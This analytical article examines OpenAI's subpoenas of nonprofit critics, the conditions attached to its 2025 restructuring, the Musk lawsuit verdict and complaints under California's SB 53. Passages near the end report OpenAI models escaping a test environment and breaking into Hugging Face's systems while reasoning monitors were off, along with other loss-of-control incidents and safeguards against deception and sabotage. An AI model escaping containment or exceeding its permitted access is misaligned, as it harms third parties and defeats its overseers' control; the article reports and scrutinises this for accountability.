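| 10 October | Kwon says discovery has closed | |
| 28 October | | The restructuring closes |

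Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to "bury us in paperwork in the critical weeks" before the attorneys general decided on its restructuring. The timing is consistent with that, but the lawsuit's schedule could also explain it. OpenAI had roughly six months, from filing its counterclaims to the end of discovery, to ask outsiders for evidence. The attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring throughout that period, so any subpoena would have looked badly timed.

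The court calendar explains when OpenAI sent Encode the subpoena, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for Encode's communications about SB 53 while the two were lobbying against each other over the bill.

But OpenAI also asked LASST for documents about SB 1047, a bill the request could not influence because Newsom had vetoed it the year before. Perhaps OpenAI's lawyers listed every policy fight they could associate with each group and asked for documents on all of them. That would be careless and unfair to the recipients, but it would not be a plan to interfere with SB 53.

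### Aggressive lawyers

The journalist Timothy Lee first accused OpenAI of using "scorched-earth legal tactics" against nonprofits to defend its own conversion from a nonprofit. He then wrote that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who always behaved this way and failed to supervise them closely, without any of its leaders wanting to harass supporters of SB 53, though he wasn't sure that this was better.

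Lee had seen something similar as a freelance writer. A publication once sent him a contract that would have made him pay its legal bills if almost anyone sued over his article. When he objected, it seemed the lawyers had suggested the clause and nobody had pushed back.

Richard Ngo, one of the twelve former employees who had asked to file a brief against the restructuring, called the phrase "scorched earth" "extremely hyperbolic". Lee replied that he had covered such cases for 20 years and never heard of a company behaving like this. Both could be partly right. The requests may have been very unusual for a nonprofit to receive, but OpenAI did not use every legal option it had. For example, when Encode refused to comply, OpenAI could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, but apparently did not.

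Ray Seilie, a litigator, told NBC News that OpenAI could also have demanded that Calvin sit for a day of questioning under oath. He thinks its choice to ask only for documents suggests it was sincerely looking for a link to Musk. That choice is reasonable evidence of restraint, although searching years of messages can cost more than a day of questioning. It also doesn't rule out that OpenAI both suspected Musk and was pleased about the time and money its critics would have to spend responding.

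Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, said the subpoenas were "100 percent intended to intimidate". He based this on how broad and unusual they were, which is good evidence that they were unreasonable but cannot establish the intent behind them.

thezvi thought that the theory of unsupervised lawyers failed to explain Kwon's behaviour. If outside counsel had gone too far, Kwon could have apologised, and the damage would have been much smaller. He defended the requests instead. By October, then, OpenAI's leadership was publicly standing behind them, whatever it had known in August.

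I think the theory works best if it separates the inquiry's subject from its breadth, and the evidence for that is fairly good.

 

Since the spring, O'Leary had been asking who funded CANI, and an OpenAI representative had told critics on a call that competitors were funding them. So the interest in funders came from the company rather than from its law firm. The demands for every document on SB 53 or OpenAI's governance look more like lawyers asking for as much as possible, and Kwon called the word "all" standard language.

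### Costs to the groups

James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, thought Kwon's approach might suit a fight between corporate giants but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He compared it to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

Free legal help spared Encode most of the direct expense, but Calvin told the San Francisco Standard that he was spending much of his time on lawyers and reporters. If the goal was to make Encode's work harder, he said, "I'm not gonna lie and say it didn't have any success", as Al-Sibai reports. He later described the episode as the most stressful period of his professional life. His colleague Sunny Gandhi told Goldman that it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you".

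After the subpoena, Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, applied for insurance against legal costs, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. Johnston called this "another way of constraining speech". The refusals were serious for a group whose work is criticising rich companies, but OpenAI had no control over the insurers and may not have foreseen their reaction.

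The subpoenas also put the Midas Project's confidential sources, including former OpenAI employees, at risk. Johnston has not said that he gave OpenAI any names. Even so, anyone deciding whether to speak to a small watchdog now has to consider that OpenAI might demand the watchdog's records.

Some nonprofit leaders told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI could undermine their credibility by implying a tie to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission, called the subpoenas "distressing" and saw them as a sign of the AI industry's "hyper competitive culture".

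The most visible groups stayed active. Encode kept lobbying for SB 53, which became law, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating the law. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the charities' petition, urged California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with the company, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). One of the coalition's members, PICO California, had received $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation with no special limits on its advocacy. The grant is some evidence against a general policy of punishing critics, although it came after the restructuring closed.

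However, the groups that kept speaking are a biased sample. If a small charity read about Johnston's insurance and decided to campaign on something else, nobody would hear about it.

### Objections from current and former staff

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's account the day it appeared. Speaking only for himself, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him using information already public.

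Achiam compared the episode to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which he considered a worse crisis, and in which the company had recognised its mistake and corrected it. He concluded from that dispute that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed "to put the little guy in our crosshairs". He also wrote that dangerous uses of power result from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. His explanation is closer to Lee's account of poor supervision than to Weissman's of a deliberate campaign.

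His criticism deserves more weight than most because he still worked at OpenAI and had something to lose. But he was reacting to Calvin's posts and did not claim to know how the company had chosen its targets or written its requests.

Steven Adler, a former employee who had signed both the court brief and the Not For Private Gain letter, suspected that "almost nobody who works at OpenAI" knew about the subpoenas. Helen Toner, the former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety research but not "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Both had opposed the company's leadership before, so their views are less surprising than Achiam's.

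OpenAI had sent the subpoenas to find out whether Musk was behind its critics, but the backlash gave him an audience for his own attack. He reposted Toner's criticism and added that "OpenAI was built on a lie", in a post that drew almost 30 million views.

### What would show intent

The effects on the groups are well documented, but they do not show whether OpenAI meant to intimidate them. A company can burden its critics heavily through carelessness, or try to intimidate them and fail.

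Some critics inferred the motive from Lehane's reputation. Calvin quoted a former campaign colleague of Lehane's who had told the New Yorker, about earlier work, "The goal was intimidation." No public document connects Lehane to the choice of subpoena recipients or the wording of the requests. His reputation might justify asking whether he had a part in the subpoenas, but it isn't evidence that he did.

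The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal messages from the summer of 2025 and its instructions to its outside lawyers. If the staff who lobbied on SB 53 had asked for the request about the bill, or if someone had recommended a subpoena because it would keep a group busy, the case for intimidation would be very strong. A memo setting out specific reasons to suspect that Musk was funding each group would support Kwon's account, as would records of OpenAI offering to accept a sworn denial or to drop the requests that had nothing to do with Musk.

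Much of this material is probably confidential, since the law generally protects a company's communications with its lawyers when it seeks legal advice. OpenAI could choose to release it. Kwon published the subpoenas so that people could judge them, but he published nothing explaining why OpenAI had picked these groups.

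## What the attorneys general and the court decided

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. They imposed conditions that gave the critics part of what they wanted. Less than seven months later, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charity.

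### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant for an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

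The Foundation's power to choose the company's directors comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, and does not depend on the size of its 26% holding. The California Department of Justice (2025) published the terms in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and Bonta's office. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. As long as the Foundation keeps it, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, or create new stock with a vote on directors (with an exception for acquisitions).

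The Foundation can dismiss directors. Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, up to a limit of one-third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If the rule means two-thirds of all shares and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement. The Foundation would be less able to protect directors if it sold shares or a stock market listing diluted its holding.

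### The conditions on safety

The most important condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against shareholders' interests. The company's certificate of incorporation now contains this rule. Page Hedley called it one of two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

The other was the Safety and Security Committee, which remains part of the Foundation. It reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can demand extra precautions or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Bonta's office receives a copy of the contract, but OpenAI does not have to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't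 tell exactly what the committee may veto, especially since the memorandum doesn't fully define a safety or security issue.

Not For Private Gain criticized the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. For the same reason, the rule probably wouldn't have stopped directors from considering shareholders' interests when OpenAI decided to subpoena its critics.

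The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. When the restructuring closed, everyone else on either board sat on both, so the power to dismiss the company's directors lay mostly with those same directors.

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, but their wording differs. California's memorandum requires this of "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation needed only two such directors, including Kolter,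 so a newcomer would count. Those who stay on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, which may help them recognise a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

The remaining conditions mostly help the attorneys general to supervise OpenAI. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. Bonta has no veto over such changes and would have to go to court to stop one. But he can hire experts to review a change at the Foundation's expense, which partly addresses the worry that state attorneys general lack the resources for this work.

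The first condition in the memorandum, OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California, has little to do with charity. Bonta listed it among his achievements, along with safety and the proper use of charitable assets, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A state that wants to keep a large employer has a reason not to push it too hard, although there is no public evidence that Bonta accepted weaker terms on anything else in return.

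### What the critics won and lost

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions. It judged the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The table compares the result with the main demands of that group and the California coalition.

| Demand | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The charity keeps control of the business | Partly won | It appoints the directors and can halt releases, but no longer manages the company |
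| The mission comes before profit | Partly won | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Partly won | They supervise the Foundation and can enforce the conditions, but have no general authority over the company's board |
| Most directors are independent | Won | The company's own board decides who counts as independent |
| The merge-and-assist promise survives | Partly won | The company adopts the charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation |
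| The charity's board has its own staff and budget | Partly won | It can use the company's staff and technology without charge |
| OpenAI is more open with the public | Partly won | It must publish annual reports, but important documents remain private |
| Someone independent values the charity's assets | Partly won | Delaware hired a financial adviser, but the coalition was still asking for an independent valuation in 2026 |
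| The charity governs AGI | Lost | It has only its safety powers and its choice of directors |
| Profits above the caps go to the charity | Lost | It has shares and a warrant instead |
| The assets go to charities independent of OpenAI | Lost | The Foundation keeps them |

The outcome looks like a success for the critics compared with the December 2024 plan, under which the charity would have had none of the safety powers. But the charity had managed the whole business under the earlier structure, so the critics mostly recovered parts of what it already had.

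Supervision by the attorneys general may be an exception. They have lost some authority because the charity now controls less. But Not For Private Gain says they may be more active in practice, since they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

The merge-and-assist promise seems only partly won, although the group treats it as saved. The group itself points out that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally. Without that, it is a published principle that directors could interpret very narrowly.

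The loss of control over AGI is also slightly less complete than Not For Private Gain suggests. The group writes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now cover AGI. But Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods still ends in 2030, or earlier if the existence of AGI is verified. So OpenAI can withhold some of its knowledge of how to build AGI from Microsoft, though the Foundation has no special right to decide what happens to the AGI itself.

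The financial result for the charity is better than early reports suggested. In January 2025 it was reportedly going to receive a stake worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates at 9% to 19% of the company. Much of the increase to $130 billion came from OpenAI's rising value. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, the earlier percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the charity's larger share accounts for $35 billion to $85 billion of the increase. But the charity gave up all profits above the investors' caps, and outsiders can't judge whether the exchange was fair without details of the old caps and the new warrant.

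Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could also bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly. It pays out only if OpenAI's shares rise tenfold in value by 2040, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion even without issuing new shares. The Foundation's ordinary shares already give it a reason to want OpenAI to grow, but the warrant gives it a reason to want that growth by 2040.

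### How far the campaigns caused the concessions

Both state investigations began before most of the critics' campaigning for nonprofit control, so OpenAI's move towards their position after that campaigning is weak evidence of their influence. Jennings opened her investigation on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. Bonta said on the day the restructuring closed that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would put the start in spring 2024.

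These dates don't support the headline of *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), an article by two leaders of EyesOnOpenAI, the California charities' coalition. The coalition first asked Bonta to act in January 2025, when his inquiry was already well under way. Public Citizen's earlier letter to him may have helped start the inquiry, but no public document confirms this.

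According to Delaware's announcement, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI told Bonta that month that its board had also listened to civic leaders, who could have included the critics but could equally have been people OpenAI had chosen to consult. Both sides had an interest in their own accounts, since elected officials like to take credit and a company would rather appear responsive than defeated.

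The content of the concessions is better evidence. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to write a primary duty to the mission into the new company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general obtained this duty, but only for safety and security decisions. The critics had also repeatedly stressed the charter in court briefs and letters, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later told the Financial Times that it was "one of the key concessions that we got".

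A specialist in charity law might have thought of changing the certificate without help. The charter is more suggestive of the critics' influence, because it is a statement on a company's website that few people outside the AI world would consider important. But the lawyer didn't mention the critics in that remark, and the office had been studying OpenAI for a year.

Musk's takeover bid may also have helped the Foundation gain the sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off the bid. Sole power to appoint directors is a good defence against a hostile buyer, so two months before the critics' open letter, OpenAI already had its own reason to give the Foundation that power. But the bid doesn't explain the safety conditions, which would not stop a takeover.

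The attorneys general probably caused most of the concessions, because they were the only negotiators who could block the deal. The campaigners seem to have influenced some of the terms. Their influence would be clearer if either state released its drafts or its correspondence with the groups.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk v. Altman went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Shortly before, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the case into liability and remedies phases and given the jury only an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. She could therefore disagree with the jury's verdict.

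The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they answered only the first question on their form, finding that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. The judge was already hearing evidence on remedies, and one of Musk's experts had spent an hour explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury was ready. The judge accepted the verdict at once. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach the trust also failed, according to Local News Matters.

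Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and the parties disputed when that period began. OpenAI argued that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit arm had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said that investment removed the limits on investors' profits. This was difficult to argue because the investment had its own profit limit.

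The judge had twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because the two sides disputed the facts and a jury could hear the evidence. After the verdict, she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Both sides then claimed more than the jury had decided. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the verdict was "a substantive one" and that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be untrue. The jurors did reject Musk's account of the timing, but they made no finding on whether OpenAI was still, in Savitt's words, a "mission-driven organization". Musk wrote on X that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity, which the jury had not found, and that the only question was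 "WHEN they did it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

His lawyer, Steven Molo, was more accurate when he said there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The jurors never decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, a question the judge had called a toss-up a year earlier. The verdict also leaves the attorneys general free to make their own case, since they were not parties to the lawsuit and Bonta expressly reserved his rights in the memorandum.

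### The appeal and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". The complaint doesn't fit the case very well, since she had twice let his claims proceed when she could have ended them. She suggested he would struggle on appeal, because appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a decision.

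OpenAI's counterclaims matter more to the groups it subpoenaed, because Musk's alleged harassment was the company's best reason for asking who funded them. In August 2025 the judge found the counterclaims "sufficient" to proceed, according to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*. But the jury in May considered only Musk's claims.

The business website Entrepreneur Loop said after the trial, in *Musk OpenAI Lawsuit Verdict*, that the dispute over the counterclaims would continue. No later ruling on them has been found. More than a year after OpenAI demanded the nonprofits' records, no court appears to have decided whether the harassment took place or whether any of the groups took part in it.

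### EyesOnOpenAI turns to Bonta and the SEC

The October 2025 conditions gave the critics specific terms to monitor. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta in May 2026 to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition also asked him to obtain an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets and to check whether the Foundation's governance protected it from conflicts of interest.

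By July OpenAI had filed its first papers for a stock market listing, so the coalition also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees share sales. On 22 July Aguilar and Bracy explained that they wanted the SEC to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its structure. They pointed out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board through its Class N stock. Investors would then depend on a charity with no financial interest in the share price.

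Competitors such as Google and Anthropic have no charity choosing their directors, but they make similar promises. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes pledges by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit humanity. The main difference is that a public official can enforce part of OpenAI's promise.

The coalition's arguments are in some tension. It told investors that the charity's power was a serious legal constraint on the company, but told Bonta that the charity was not independent enough to use that power. Both claims could be true, because an unused power is still a risk to shareholders if an attorney general might one day force the charity to use it.

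Aguilar and Bracy also wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Jennings had, however, hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and fair treatment of the charity was one of her stated aims. But her announcement of the approval included no valuation, and in California's memorandum Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair.

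The article reported that Bonta's office had confirmed, in response to a public records request, that it was investigating OpenAI.

### Checking the 20 concessions

On 21 July 2026, the day before the article appeared, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents were involved in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The incident tested the mission-only rule, because deciding how to contain a model is a safety decision.

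Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance that September and found several decisions hard to reconcile with the rule. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. The systems that monitor models' reasoning were not running on the tests.

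These facts are good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence that directors put shareholders first, since staff can make careless decisions without the board knowing. Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier problems, and it called the company only "potentially noncompliant".

The group gave each of the 20 concessions a status:

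| Status in September 2026 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; charter still published |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
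| To be determined | 2 | Second Foundation-only director; first annual report |

"Presumed" mostly means that the group had seen no sign of a breach. The public therefore had to trust that OpenAI was complying with at least eight of the concessions, although the attorneys general may have known more.

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony gives no dates for the delays. The committee had similar powers before October 2025, so some of the delays may predate the agreement.

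The group found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. It had begun hiring for its grant programmes and planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, only about 0.5% of its stake, which had grown to nearly $200 billion.

At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The company builds the models, so it makes sense for it to employ the safety researchers, but Taylor's description leaves out the Foundation's duty to check their work, the main power it kept in the restructuring.

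### Paul Christiano and the OpenAI Report Card

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had once worked at the company, to the Foundation's board. He became the second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. His appointment met one of the five tests Not For Private Gain had set in November 2025, which was to appoint a new director with relevant expertise. It also clearly satisfied the agreement as Delaware worded it. California's wording leaves room to argue that Christiano doesn't count because he was not a "current" director when OpenAI signed, but even the company's critics have accepted that he does.

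They accepted it grudgingly in the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website assessing the first year of the agreement. The *Report Card* quotes from "our" May 2026 letter to Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI sent him a letter on the same subject that month, so the coalition almost certainly published the site.

The coalition concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for the Foundation's control of the company "but not the intent". Two of the Foundation's 11 directors were now independent of the company's board. Two others, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. The coalition says Christiano was appointed "at the last minute", which is unfair, since by its own account he arrived about six weeks before the deadline.

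Its evidence on conflicts of interest is stronger. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held Cerebras shares. Altman had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These ties don't prove that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone voted improperly, but they matter because the board decides which of its own members are independent.

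In its section on AI safety, the coalition writes that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but later says this happened over roughly two years. At least two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. The coalition also says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, found no change to the mission since the restructuring. The two groups may be referring to different texts, because the memorandum protects the wording in the certificate of incorporation, while the coalition is complaining about a mission statement.

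Finally, the coalition says the Foundation must properly staff its safety committee. The actual condition is less specific and requires the company to supply whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. A staff shortage would therefore be as much a sign that the Foundation had not asked for people as that the company had refused to supply them.

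### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the Report Card directly, but it had taken several steps on safety by then. It assigned the Foundation's committee to oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, slowed some training and promised new safeguards. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring.

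Outside assessors could supply much of the technical expertise that part-time directors lack. They would help the Foundation most if they reported to its safety committee as well as to the company. They cannot halt a release, so the committee would still have to act on their findings.

California sued OpenAI the same day, over 80 incidents in which it said the company had lost control of its AI systems, including the attack on Hugging Face. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reported the lawsuit on 17 November. It is not clear whether Bonta's office is relying on the memorandum, other state laws, or both. If it is relying on the memorandum, a judge may have to decide what counts as a safety and security issue, a term OpenAI and the attorneys general left largely undefined.

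## Complaints under California's AI safety law and the inquiry into anonymous accounts

After October 2025, OpenAI's critics could no longer stop the restructuring, and only the attorneys general could enforce the conditions attached to it. The Midas Project turned to SB 53, an AI safety law that took effect in January 2026. Encode had helped draft the law, and OpenAI had asked about it in its subpoena to Nathan Calvin. In the OpenAI Files, Tyler Johnston had already compared the company's promises with its conduct. A company can often break a promise on its website without breaking the law, but SB 53 made some of those promises enforceable. Johnston also began to investigate the AI industry's political spending, partly with the journalist Taylor Lorenz.

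### How SB 53 makes a company's promises binding

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but it does not set how safe a model must be. The table lists the law's main duties.

| Subject | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and keep to what it has published |
| Risk assessments | Publish the results of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducts |
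| Honesty | Make no misleading statements about its compliance |
| Incidents | Tell California regulators within 15 days if unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injury or damage, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Security | Describe how it protects its models from theft and tampering |
| Whistleblowers | Refrain from punishing employees who report dangers |

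Fortune (2026) is the source for the reporting deadlines. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

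That threshold is very high, but a developer can break the law without causing a catastrophe if it ignores its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the seriousness of the violation and is at most $1 million per violation. An outside group like the Midas Project can publish an allegation and hope that he acts on it.

The law's weakness is that each company chooses the rules it must follow. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". A company that makes few or vague promises is also harder to catch breaking them. OpenAI's first dispute under the law was about this kind of vagueness.

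### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, wrote that the case might become the first test of the law.

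Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with high cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that works against its developers' intentions. Examples include deceiving the developers, sabotaging safety research and hiding what the model can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

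OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, the company had said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

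The admission helps OpenAI because a court might hesitate to fine a company for a reasonable reading of an unclear document. But it also raises the question of why OpenAI waited until the release to say what the document meant. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. Calvin disagreed that the rule was unclear, writing on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

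Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is some evidence that the newer model had long-range autonomy, but a model can lead its competitors and still fall below the level at which OpenAI thinks extra safeguards are needed.

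OpenAI's treatment of the cybersecurity risk is better evidence for the critics. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the high category, but was treating it as high because it could not rule this out. If it had treated autonomy the same way, the misalignment safeguards would have applied even under its own interpretation of the framework. There may be a good reason to be more cautious about one capability than the other, but OpenAI's reported reply doesn't give one.

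The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during hacking exercises. KQED noted that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used widely inside the company. The attack involved different models, so it can't prove that OpenAI broke the law in February, but it does show why the safeguards mattered.

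### The September complaint about missing risk assessments

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53. The company committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine which precautions OpenAI took.

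On 14 September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had released three major models since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. For each model, it published a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. None of the cards assigns a risk tier in any of the four categories.

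This complaint is much easier to check than the one in February, because anyone can read a system card and see whether it includes a tier, without judging how autonomous the model is. Johnston told Fortune that companies were free to choose their own rules, and that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, but its published answer did not explain the missing tiers. The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the newer framework describes work that OpenAI does elsewhere, which fits poorly with the company's statement in that framework that it will assign tiers to each new model.

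The Preparedness Framework fills part of the gap. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under it and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. Anyone who read that rating knew Astra was dangerous in this respect, so the public lost little from the missing tier for cyber offence. But the Midas Project says the framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, OpenAI had published nothing equivalent for that category, less than two months after disclosing that its models had escaped from a test.

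In a September statement on AI policy, OpenAI said that for Astra it had introduced monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. These are sensible precautions against losing control of a model, and they weaken the suggestion that OpenAI released Astra without thinking about that risk. But they don't answer the complaint that the company failed to do what it had legally committed itself to do.

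It is also unclear whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately or never assigned them. If it assigned them privately, it mainly failed to inform the public, but never assigning them would be more serious because the precautions in the framework depend on the tier. OpenAI could settle this by releasing the assessments with any dangerous details removed.

The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier separately. Either sum would be small for OpenAI. A finding that it had broken its own safety rules could hurt the company more, especially while it was preparing to go public.

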